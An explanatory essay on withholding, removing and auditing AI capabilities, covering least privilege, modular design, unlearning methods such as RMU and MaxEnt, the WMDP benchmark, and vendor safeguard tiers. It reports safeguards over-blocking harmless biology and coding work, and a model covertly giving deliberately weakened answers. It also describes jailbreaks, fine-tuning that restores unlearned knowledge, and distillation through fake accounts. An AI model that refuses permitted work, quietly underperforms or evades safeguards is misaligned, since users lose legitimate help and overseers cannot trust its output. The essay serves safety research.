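# Monolithic and Modular AI Systems: Can Capabilities Be Switched On, Withheld and Audited?

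## What it means to control a capability in one network or in a system of parts

A capability is an AI system's ability to perform a particular type of task, such as translating German, finding flaws in software or planning an experiment with a virus. A large AI model learns many capabilities in one course of training and stores them all in the same set of numbers. A modular system instead divides the work among parts with separate functions, which pass information to each other through defined interfaces. The difference matters because some capabilities that are useful to one person would be dangerous in the hands of another. A developer who wants to provide one capability without the rest needs a way to control it separately, and researchers disagree about whether a single network allows this.

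*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployment that gives advanced virology knowledge only to a vetted biosecurity laboratory, while the model works equally well for everyone on everything else. The paper calls the set of capabilities that a user or deployment should have its capability profile. In this example, only the laboratory's profile includes advanced virology.

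Controlling a capability such as virology means being able to enable, withhold and audit it. Enabling means that the laboratory gets the capability at full strength. Withholding means that the public cannot get it, even by trying. Auditing means that somebody, perhaps an outside inspector, can establish whether a particular copy of the model has it. Success at one of these does not ensure success at the others. If a model never learned virology, neither the public nor the laboratory can get it from that model. An inspector may also find virology in a model and have no way to remove it.

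### Least privilege

People wanted to grant powers one at a time long before large language models existed. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out design principles for computers that many people share. In one of its examples, an airline's reservation agent can book and cancel seats for passengers whose names the agent can supply, and a boarding agent can also print the full passenger list. The airline may want to keep that list from the reservation agent so that a police request for it reaches someone with the authority to review it.

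Their principle of least privilege generalises from cases like this: every user and every program should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". An accident then does less damage, and when someone suspects misuse there are fewer programs to audit. A companion principle in the same paper, least common mechanism, warns that any machinery which all users share is a potential path for information between them. A network that serves the public and the laboratory from the same numbers is about as much shared machinery as one could have. (Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings of trouble, not as absolute rules, so this is a reason for suspicion and no more.)

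They also distinguished all-or-nothing systems, which either isolate users or share things with all of them equally, from controlled-sharing systems, which specify who may access each item. Access to AI models is still close to all-or-nothing. Companies vet users and offer tiers, but as Roland and colleagues point out, a tier usually applies to a whole model, so the user gets either all of its capabilities or a model that is weaker in all areas.

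Controlled sharing worked for files because files are separate objects. An engineer can isolate each one and check every request to access it. Capabilities in a neural network are harder to control this way, and explaining why requires a rough picture of what is inside the network.

### Inside a trained network

A neural network is a large arrangement of simple calculations, and its parameters are the numbers those calculations use. Most parameters are weights, which multiply the inputs to each small computing unit. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). A language model takes text and returns a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

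Nobody types the parameters in. During pretraining, the long first stage, the model predicts the next token in billions or trillions of tokens of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm corrects it. The size of the error is the loss, $L$, which is large when the model gave the true next token a low probability. The gradient of the loss, $\nabla L$, records for every parameter how the loss would change if that parameter moved a little. Gradient descent then moves all the parameters $\theta$ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

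$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. In an ordinary network a virology article and a cookery column adjust the same parameters, one after the other, and nothing in the procedure reserves any of them for either subject.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. It needs a tiny fraction of the computation of pretraining, and anyone who has the parameters can do it. It therefore matters a lot whether a model is open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the parameters for download, or closed, meaning outsiders can only send it text through an interface.

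Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each token travels up the stack as a list of numbers, and each block adds something to the list. A block has two main layers. The attention layer moves information between tokens, so that in "the virus binds to the receptor" the numbers for "binds" can take in information about "the virus". The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, also called the feedforward layer, then works on each token separately, multiplying its numbers by a large table of weights, applying a simple non-linear function, and multiplying again (Rose-Hulman lecture slides, 2025). An MLP layer is fairly easy to widen or split into pieces, and Roland and colleagues attach removable modules at this layer.

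### Monolithic, modular, end-to-end, compound

In a monolithic system, a single trained network does the whole task. A modular system has parts with separate functions and defined interfaces, and those parts may be inside one network or be separate programs. A compound system combines several models, tools and pieces of ordinary code. "End-to-end" means that the developer trains the system as a whole, from raw input to final output.

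*Autonomous decisions* (Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, 2024) uses ChatGPT to illustrate the contrast between one network and a system of parts. It describes the version launched in 2022 as a single language model with further training for conversation. Later versions were compound systems. When a user asked for 3456 × 3678, the language model wrote a short Python script, the system ran it as an ordinary program, and the model put the result into a sentence. A developer can stop such a system from running scripts with one line of configuration. But deleting a part removes a capability only if no other part has it, and the language model may still be able to do some multiplication from its own weights.

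These categories overlap, and "end-to-end" causes the most confusion. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, count a driving system as end-to-end when its developers optimise the whole path from sensors to driving plan for the final driving task, even if the system has plenty of internal structure. UniAD, one of their main examples, has recognisable components for detection, tracking, mapping, prediction and planning, all of which serve the final plan. The network that Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz describe is also end-to-end. It has a common trunk and two outputs, one that controls the vehicle and one that reports the surrounding vehicles and road in readable form. An inspector could learn a good deal from the second output, but the controls come from the first, so they may not be based on what the second reports.

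Separate programs can also depend on each other more than they appear to. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* calls this problem CACE, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything": if the values of one input to a learned model shift, the model's use of all its other inputs may shift too. Suppose one program detects pedestrians and a second, trained on the first one's output, plans the route. Improving the detector can make the planner worse, because the planner has adapted to the old detector's mistakes. In practice, engineers have to change and test the two programs together. Counting the parts of a system therefore helps little in judging control. It is more useful to ask whether everything relevant has to pass through a given boundary, and whether anyone can check what passes.

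### Suppression and removal

When a model refuses virology questions after being trained to do so, it may have lost its knowledge of virology, or it may still have all of that knowledge and have only learned to refuse. Suppression means stopping a capability from showing while the network still has it. Removal means changing the network so that regaining the capability would take about as much training as learning it the first time.

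*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies the difference in very small networks whose outputs indicate which attributes an input has. Training makes a network's output for attribute B small while preserving its output for attribute A. In some of these networks, the internal representation encodes A and B in opposite directions along one line. Restoring the old value of a bias, a constant term at the output, was then enough to bring back detection of B. The more drastic remedy of erasing B's direction from the representation also erases A's. This is a small example of entanglement, in which the capability one wants to remove shares its parameters with one that should stay.

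A model's outputs cannot show whether a capability has been removed or only suppressed. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this. The researchers trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean text, and a second model, the "oracle", on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle's outputs on both languages until the difference between the two was close to zero. The bilingual model now behaved as if it had never seen Korean, but when the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps, it learned the language much faster than the oracle. A freshly initialised network that had been trained to imitate the same oracle learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did, so the bilingual model's knowledge of Korean must have survived in its weights.

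The usual test is therefore elicitation by fine-tuning, in which a tester trains the model briefly on the removed subject, measures how much of the capability returns, and compares the result with a model that was never trained on it. In their larger experiments, Roland and colleagues allow the tester about half a million tokens per subject, which for virology is a little over one per cent of the text on that subject in the original training data.

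There is an obvious objection, which is that a model fine-tuned on virology learns virology, so that some of what "returns" is new. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a neat way around it. They start from a strict definition. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If a procedure $U$ has really removed the answer $Y$ from the weights $\theta$, the weights afterwards should be no different from what they would have been had the answer been the other one. In the notation of information theory, the mutual information is zero:

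$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

Nobody can compute this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They apply an unlearning method to a set of independent facts, fine-tune the model on 628 of them, and test it on 157 others. Because the facts are independent, knowing the 628 doesn't help the model guess the 157. If accuracy on the 157 recovers anyway, those facts must have been in the weights throughout, and fine-tuning only undid whatever was hiding them. For facts learned in pretraining, fine-tuning recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy with every unlearning method they tried, when unlearning had left the model's other abilities largely intact.

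The more common version of the test counts how much training it takes to bring a capability back. A fast return shows that the capability was there, but a slow return could mean either that it was absent or that something makes this particular network hard to train on the subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) show in *DETER* that the second can happen. They pretrained a model of about a billion parameters on text with the most medical fifth removed, and every 50 steps they added a step that trained it to predict medical text worse. This model needed 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning to match an ordinary model on medical papers. A model with the same filtering but without the added steps needed 0.10 million. If the amount of retraining measured only what a network lacks, the second model should have needed nearly as much as the first, because it had also skipped the medical text, but it needed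 only about a twentieth.

It seems better to treat the effort needed to relearn a capability as what Saltzer and Schroeder call a work factor, a measure of how hard a protection is to get around, which we compare with the attacker's resources. They also explain that auditing for absence is hard because "nobody can do this" is a negative requirement, and proving it would mean anticipating every possible attack. An adversary with enough data can teach some virology even to a model that never saw any in training.

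Terminology varies between authors. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, sorts methods by whether they are intended for removal or suppression. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses "capability suppression" for both, and for filtering the training data. It also notes that researchers dispute whether unlearning methods truly remove knowledge. *Position* (2026) proposes reserving "machine unlearning" for methods whose result matches a model that never trained on the data.

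### The case for parts and the case for wholes

Driving systems built as a pipeline of modules are simpler to debug, according to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), and engineers can improve or replace one stage without rebuilding the rest. A developer can also control access to a capability by not shipping the part that provides it. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, whose company Mobileye sells engineered driving systems, argue that each subsystem needs far fewer examples than one large network would. In their argument, restricting what a system can learn introduces some error, because the restrictions never fit the world perfectly, but reduces the error from overfitting to limited data.

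The same argument also supports using a single network, because with enough data the restrictions of a modular design become what limits the system. Guan and colleagues describe how this happens in driving. Engineers tune the perception module to detection scores that may have little to do with good planning, and the planner receives a simplified summary that omits details from the original sensor data. *Beyond Planning* (2026) makes the related point that errors accumulate across hand-made boundaries between modules, and that training the whole system end to end reduces them.

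The driving debate is about accuracy and maintenance. Neither side has to consider a user who tries to reach a module the developer switched off, so the debate doesn't transfer directly to virology. The worry about badly placed boundaries still applies, though. If virology texts also taught a model about vaccines or the immune system, then, as *Position* argues, a model that truly matches one trained without those texts must lose that knowledge too. Glarou and Jaggi's billion-parameter models give some idea of the size of this effect. When they filtered out medical text, with no further suppression, the loss on the correct answers to medical questions rose by 1.27. It also rose by 0.44 on biology questions, which the filtering was not meant to make harder, and by 0.03 on general questions.

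## Withholding capabilities from outside the network

A developer can avoid the side effects of filtering by training on everything, leaving the finished network as it is, and controlling what each person can get out of it. Anthropic does this with its most capable model, which it sells under two names with identical weights. Claude Fable is open to everyone and has safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos has some of those safeguards lifted and is available only to people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

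Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Anthropic also tested Mythos 5 on predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a skill that helps with gene therapy and could also help someone design a dangerous virus. The model did better than specialised protein models. Anthropic had not explicitly trained it for the task, so there was no dedicated virus-shell training that the company could have left out.

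### Refusal training

Some of the withholding happens inside the weights. After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on dangerous requests paired with the refusals they want, or reward it for refusing, until it tends to decline such requests by itself. This suppresses a capability without removing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 describes a "helpful-only" version of the model that exists during training and has no safeguards. Evaluators can use it to measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse.

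Refusals trained into the weights are the same for everyone, because the model receives only text and cannot verify that a user works in, say, a biosecurity laboratory. Refusals also vary between versions. In tests with a single harmful request, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, though it improved when Anthropic added the safety instructions from its consumer site. To change a trained refusal, a developer has to retrain the model and check that nothing else has changed. Anthropic therefore adds further checks outside the network, which it can set differently for different customers.

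### One request, step by step

Suppose a hospital engineer learns that one of the hospital's servers has a known flaw. She asks Fable 5.1 for a working exploit, hoping a demonstration will persuade her managers to pay for the repair.

The network processes her text like any other. A probe screens all traffic for signs of cybersecurity content by checking the network's activations, the lists of numbers that each block passes to the next. A question about a curry recipe would pass at this point, but her request is flagged and goes on to a safety classifier, a separate language model that Anthropic has trained to recognise risky exchanges. The probe's and classifier's results together determine whether the system blocks the conversation, and it does block requests for exploits.

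On most of Anthropic's interfaces, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answers in Fable's place, and she sees a notice of the switch. Opus 4.8 may help her or refuse. Customers who build their own software on Fable have to set up this fallback themselves, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic also keeps the exchange for 30 days by default to look for attacks spread over many requests.

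If she had worked for a vetted security firm with access to Mythos, the same words would have gotten her an answer from the same weights that run Fable. Mythos and Fable differ only in the checks that Anthropic applies.

Anthropic trained the cyber classifiers on exchanges that break its rules, which it altered to resemble the attacks it worries about most. It also kept adding new attacks generated by its automated testers. It gave extra weight to long, multi-step tasks that the model carries out by itself, because these would make large-scale abuse possible. Anthropic trains the biology classifier on examples it produces from a written "constitution", a set of rules about what to allow and what to block.

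The classifiers triggered so consistently on Anthropic's cyber tests that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8, and the company didn't report separate cyber results for it. With the safeguards off, the same weights did far better. In one test, which asks for working exploits against an old version of Firefox with some of its usual defences missing, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts. Opus 5, a newer model than the fallback, succeeded in 131. The capability is still in the network, but the public gets the fallback model's abilities instead. The fallback therefore has to be useful without being dangerous, which gets harder as models improve, because a newer Opus would be more helpful to both the hospital engineer and a criminal. In November 2026 cyber requests still went to Opus 4.8, although Anthropic had already released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

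### Access profiles

At the launch on 9 June 2026, Anthropic announced three capability profiles for one set of weights. The public got Fable 5, with all safeguards on. Members of Project Glasswing, a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers, got Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted. A few biomedical researchers were to get a profile with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted but the cyber safeguards still on. Because these profiles differ by subject, they come close to what Roland and colleagues want for their virology laboratory.

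Vetting also makes classification easier, because it is hard to tell from a request for an exploit whether the person means well. A developer can learn more by checking once who the applicant is and where they work. But vetting is slow. When version 5.1 came out in September, Anthropic had enrolled only the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, and its Cyber Verification Program did not yet include Mythos. Only a set of US organisations had access to Mythos then, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Version 5.2 followed on 9 November, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes both programmes as recently expanded. Security teams and life scientists can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through them.

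Anthropic also shares the capability by restricting the task instead of the user. Its product Claude Security scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs for a person to review. It runs on Mythos, and any enterprise customer can buy it. As *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) explains, these customers get the model's findings but cannot prompt it. This prevents them from asking it for an exploit.

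OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its own cyber-capable models, giving unrestricted access only to vetted security researchers and to government and corporate partners, according to Axios. The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists GPT-6 Cyber separately from OpenAI's general model, GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Cyber scored 61% on a test of cyberattack scenarios and Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%, but the scores aren't really comparable because each company's comes from a different set of tasks.

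### How well the safeguards hold

For the June launch, Anthropic ran offensive cyber evaluations with the system set to block requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 made no progress on the evaluations. Nobody was trying to evade the safeguards, so the result shows that the classifiers detect hacking when the user doesn't disguise it.

Attackers disguise harmful requests to get past a model's safeguards, and a method that succeeds is called a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak works across many different requests, so it is much more useful to attackers than one that works only once. Anthropic paid outside researchers to look for one in a bug bounty, and they found none in over 1,000 hours of testing. One external partner also tried harmful single requests combined with 30 publicly known jailbreak methods, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. But the UK AI Security Institute,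 a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak during brief initial testing.

That last result should probably count for more than the 1,000 hours, because a skilled team made progress in a short time, and a state or a criminal group could keep trying for months. The term "universal jailbreak" is also not firmly defined. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that in July Anthropic was still working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a standard definition.

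Anthropic accepts that it probably cannot prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It aims to make them slow and difficult enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's work factor again, except that the defender can watch the attack in progress and respond. The developer cannot do this when someone fine-tunes a downloaded model in private.

The response can also be quick. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on both models after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, supply an exploit. Anthropic suspended both models worldwide. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the models returned the next day with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocked the Amazon researchers' method in over 99% of cases. Poireault also reported that it flagged harmless requests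 more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

### What legitimate users lose

Anthropic set the safeguards cautiously at launch, and on average they triggered in under 5% of sessions. That sounds low, but malicious users are presumably rare. Suppose that one session in 10,000 is malicious and that the classifiers catch every one of them. If they trigger in 5% of all sessions, then 500 of those 10,000 fall back to the weaker model, and 499 of the 500 are innocent. (The one in 10,000 is invented, but any small number leads to much the same place.)

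Biology users were the most affected, because Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the company could not separate dangerous queries from legitimate ones more precisely in time for the launch. Live-vaccine developers have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on snake venom. A request from such a project can look just like one from somebody building a weapon, and a capable attacker would try to make a request look like legitimate research. Anthropic chose to release the model with the broad block because refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

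Some users reported that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and that sessions stopped mid-task, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). On 7 August Anthropic released a retrained classifier. It had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and generated new training data from the revised text. In its tests, biology fallbacks dropped by about 85%, while the classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research. If that is right, most of what the first version blocked was harmless. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology now mostly reach Fable. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the fallback model, now Opus 5 for biology, so professional biologists need vetted access to use Fable, the stronger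 model, for this work.

Anthropic made the cyber safeguards more precise in September. With version 5.1, it began to let the public use Fable to find vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write. Users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session because of this and other changes. The classifiers still redirect requests to write exploits or to find flaws in binaries, the compiled files that companies ship to customers. Anthropic uses the form of the code as a rough sign of intent, because defenders usually have the source code of what they are defending and attackers often do not. It acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to examine a binary, and their requests are redirected too.

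A classifier can also misfire on work that has little to do with its subject. Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a set of 66 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer, mostly in areas such as computational biology, physics simulation, formal proofs and making graphics processors run faster. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. In a footnote that paddo quotes, Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". Paddo points out that none of the listed areas is cybersecurity. The gap is a little over three tasks, but its exact size is uncertain because each score has a standard error of up to two points. Opus 4.8 did the tasks where the safeguards intervened and may have completed some of them, so the safeguards may have intervened on more tasks than the gap suggests.

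By version 5.2, withholding capabilities seems to reduce performance on general work only slightly. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific tasks, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. The standard error on this benchmark was around four points with version 5.1, so a difference of 0.7 could easily be chance. The earlier five-point gap was on a different benchmark, so these results don't show that it has closed. Retuning can help a great deal. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's classifiers triggered on 42% of one coding benchmark before the changes it made for Opus 5 and on 5% afterwards, with little change in how well they resisted attack.

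How much these drawbacks matter depends on the alternative. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the first system card, argues that without the safeguards, Anthropic would have withheld the new model from the public and everyone would have used Opus all the time, so falling back to Opus in 5% of sessions is an improvement. This seems right for most customers, but a virologist benefits less, having got Opus for nearly everything at launch and still getting it for virology.

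Combining two models with different training also has a stranger drawback. According to the system card for version 5.1, as paddo quotes it, Fable with its fallbacks "measures slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone". This is because Mythos would have refused some of the requests that the classifiers redirect, whereas the fallback models, which are less capable, answer them.

### Limits that users could not see

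At launch, Anthropic also withheld a capability in a way that users could not detect. It did not want competitors to use Fable 5 to develop frontier language models, so it made Fable 5 answer those requests less well instead of switching to another model. The launch system card, which Willison (2026) quotes, lists methods such as modifying the prompt, adding "steering vectors" (fixed sets of numbers that push the network's activations in a chosen direction) and fine-tuning a small number of parameters. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

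A user could therefore mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the model's best effort. Critics felt that a tool should either do what someone asks or make clear that it won't (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic soon replaced the hidden limits with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, reproduces the company's statement, which explained that visible safeguards take longer to build because people can probe them, so they have to be robust. Anthropic said it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly and release them sooner, but it now called that choice "the wrong tradeoff".

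The hidden version also made auditing harder. When a fallback is visible, an outside tester knows which model produced the answer and can leave that answer out of the results. A tester who measured Fable's skill at AI research under the hidden limits could have recorded a low score and concluded that the model lacked the ability.

### Where the approach stops working

Controlling a capability from outside the network has considerable advantages. Between June and September, Anthropic tightened the boundary once and loosened it twice, and it did not have to replace the main model for the first two changes. It can also give a vetted laboratory the full capability without maintaining a second network. In the more than 95% of sessions with no fallback, Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5, according to Anthropic.

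These safeguards depend on recognising risky requests and on the developer running the model. The probe, the classifier, the fallback and the account check run on servers that Anthropic controls and are not part of the weights. If a company publishes its weights, a user can run the network without any of these checks. Even if the company also publishes a classifier, the user can leave it off. Only refusal training comes with the weights, and anyone who can fine-tune the model can train against it. Someone who stole the weights of a closed model could do the same.

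A capability can spread without the weights leaking. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on a stronger model's answers, and the new model picks up some of the stronger one's abilities. Anthropic has found people doing this through thousands of fake accounts, and it warns that they could release the resulting models without adequate safeguards. Fable's classifiers also check for distillation and send suspected attempts to a weaker model, but distillation is harder to recognise than a request for an exploit, because each question may be ordinary on its own.

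A developer that wants to publish a model's weights but withhold a capability has to change the weights before release. It can try to train the capability out or confine it to a module that it then deletes, as in GRAM, the method of Roland and colleagues.

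## Removing a capability after training

Ordinary training doesn't reserve parameters for any subject, so a developer can't remove virology from a model before publishing its weights by simply deleting one set of parameters. If a unit that already helps with one task is also useful for another, both tasks come to depend on it.

### A network with three hidden units

Imagine a network with three hidden units, the small computing units between its input and its output. Task A is answering questions about vaccines, and task B is modifying a virus. Unit 1 is useful only for A and unit 3 only for B. Unit 2 responds to descriptions of how viruses enter cells, and both tasks need it. If $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ are the outputs of the units, the network's scores on the two tasks are

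$$y_A = h_1 + h_2, \qquad y_B = h_2 + h_3$$

Suppose each unit outputs 1 on a relevant question, so that both scores are 2. If the developer deletes units 2 and 3, which are all that B uses, B's score falls to 0, but A's also falls to 1 because A uses unit 2. If the developer deletes only unit 3, A's score stays at 2, but B's falls only to 1.

The developer could also keep all the units and set to zero the two weights that connect units 2 and 3 to B's output. A then works perfectly and B scores 0, even though the network still computes everything B needs. Anyone who fine-tunes the network has to restore only those two weights to recover B.

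After deleting units 2 and 3, the developer might retrain the network on vaccine questions to restore A. But the easiest way to restore A may be to rebuild something like unit 2, which would also bring back half of B.

### Making a narrow model from a broad one

One way to avoid having to remove capabilities would be to train only on the task one wants. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, found a case where this fails. They trained small networks to tell whether the number of ones at certain positions in a string of zeros and ones was odd or even. Four simple tasks each involved four positions, and a composite task involved all sixteen. Of 40 networks trained on all five tasks, 27 learned the composite one within two billion examples, but none of the 40 trained on the composite task alone did.

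This is probably because a network that can already do the simple tasks only has to combine four answers. A network that can't do them has to find a pattern across sixteen positions at once. Michaud and colleagues call their task contrived and point out that nobody needs to train a self-driving car on a broad collection of text. But if a useful skill does depend on other skills in this way, a developer has to train a model broadly first and then cut it down.

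They also trained networks on two separate families of these tasks, then pruned them by deleting the units that mattered least to the first family's composite task. The aim was to keep that task and remove the second family's composite task. Even after they pruned as far as the first task allowed, a little retraining often recovered some performance on the second. The amount recovered varied with the random starting point of training, and in some networks the two tasks were separate enough for pruning to work.

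They got better results by training the network further on the wanted task before pruning, with a penalty on the size of each unit's weights:

$$R(\theta) = \sum_{g} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}$$

Here $g$ is the group of weights belonging to one unit. If a unit contributes little to the wanted task, keeping its weights large raises the total loss, so training shrinks the whole group towards zero. After this treatment, the researchers could not recover the unwanted task at any level of pruning.

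The evidence is thinner for language models. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B to make a small model for Python code. For a given size and amount of data, pruning followed by some retraining worked better than training a small model from scratch or distilling one from a larger model. But deleting units at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least relevant to Python. This suggests that the model has no distinct set of Python units, or at least none that their method could find. They also tested the pruned models only on Python, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models lost other abilities.

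### Unlearning

Post-hoc unlearning fine-tunes the model's weights on two sets of examples, without removing any units. The forget data cover what the model should no longer know, such as virology papers, and the retain data cover what it should keep.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the network's activations, which researchers also call its representations. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) gives its loss as

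$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert M_\theta(t) - c\,u \rVert^2\right] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert M_\theta(t) - M_{\text{ref}}(t) \rVert^2\right]$$

where $M_\theta(t)$ is the representation of token $t$ in the model being trained, $M_{\text{ref}}(t)$ is its representation in the original model, and $L_x$ is the number of tokens in the text $x$. The first term applies to forget data. It pushes the representation of every token towards $c\,u$, where $u$ is a direction chosen at random before training starts and $c$ sets how far to push. The later layers then receive something close to noise. The second term holds the representations of retain data where they were, and $\alpha$ sets how much that matters.

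According to the same paper, RMU is very sensitive to keywords. Once a hazardous concept appears in a prompt, RMU also distorts the representations of all the tokens after it. This suggests that the model detects hazardous concepts and scrambles its representations in response, rather than having lost its knowledge of them. A network can hardly detect virology without keeping some information about it.

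MaxEnt, short for "maximising entropy", targets the model's outputs instead. On forget data, it trains the model to give every possible next token the same probability, the most uncertain prediction possible. On retain data, it keeps the ordinary training loss.

### What the WMDP benchmark measures

To tell whether unlearning has worked, researchers need a test of dangerous knowledge that they can safely publish. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) built one, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), from multiple-choice questions written by experts. The released version has 3,668 questions (*Exploration Hacking*, 2026), with roughly 1,270 on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry (*Distinguishable Deletion*, 2026).

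It is a proxy because the questions avoid the most dangerous material and ask instead about things that lead up to it, are closely related to it or form part of it. The experts also set aside 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, which is some evidence that the proxy works.

Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy on average. Li and colleagues tested CUT, an early form of RMU. CUT pushed the model's representations in a direction meant to represent a novice's ignorance of the subject, whereas RMU uses a random direction. On Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, CUT lowered accuracy from 65.5% to 29.3% on biology and from 42.9% to 24.9% on cybersecurity. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects,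 fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

The damage was uneven across subjects, which the average does not show. The model kept its general knowledge of biology and computer science, but its scores dropped sharply on MMLU's virology and computer security questions, which cover introductory material that Li and colleagues wanted to keep. Their retain data was general Wikipedia text, which did not distinguish the virology to keep from the virology to remove. They had also collected retain data on neighbouring subjects, but found that CUT worked better when the retain data was quite different from the forget data, because otherwise the model relearned what it was supposed to lose. The same difficulty arose in the toy network, where repairing task A brought back part of B.

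A high score on WMDP does not prove that a model is dangerous. Li and colleagues note that the model may know the facts but be unable to combine them into the steps needed to build a weapon. They take a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge. That seems reasonable for a model nobody has tampered with, but much less so for one just trained to do badly on the subject.

### The knowledge comes back

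Li and colleagues tested for hidden knowledge by training simple classifiers to pick out the right answers from the unlearned model's internal activations. The classifiers did only slightly better than chance. They also tried an automated jailbreak on a larger model, Yi-34B, using two questions. The jailbreak succeeded on the original model in under 50 steps, but got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500.

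Fine-tuning, by contrast, recovered most of the lost accuracy. Deeb and Roger took the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released, retrained it on some of the forgotten facts, and measured whether others returned. They first had to prepare a reduced version of WMDP, because several of the original questions rely on the same piece of information, and retraining on one could teach the model the answer to another.

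Deeb and Roger tested whether the retain term protects the unwanted knowledge by limiting how far the weights can move. They unlearned the dates of twentieth-century events with increasing force. Even when RMU had pushed accuracy on the retain questions down to 25%, retraining still brought most of the dates back. Facts that a model had learned only in fine-tuning were easier to remove. When they taught a model invented birthdays and then unlearned them, retraining restored less than 35% of the accuracy for two of the three unlearning methods they studied. Experiments that teach a model something new and then unlearn it can therefore overstate how well a method works on knowledge from pretraining.

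Recovery does not require examples of the forgotten subject. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that fine-tuning a model unlearned with RMU on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capability. Ten unrelated examples can't have taught the model the subject, so the knowledge must still have been in the model after unlearning.

MaxEnt did no better in the experiments of Roland and colleagues. They report results as a compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training compute that would produce the same loss, so an ordinary model scores 1. On a collection of children's stories, MaxEnt reduced the ratio for the unwanted story topics to 0.84, and a short fine-tuning on 128 passages per topic raised it to 0.98. For models that had never seen those topics, fine-tuning raised the ratio from 0.78 to 0.87. The 0.78 is high because children's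 stories have a lot in common whatever their topic. Similarly, MaxEnt made an 800-million-parameter model trained on real text much worse at subjects such as virology, but fine-tuning reversed most of the effect.

Unlearning is also an awkward way to offer several capability profiles, because it produces a new set of weights for each one. Roland and colleagues needed five complete models to serve the five profiles in their experiment.

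### Distilling the unlearned model

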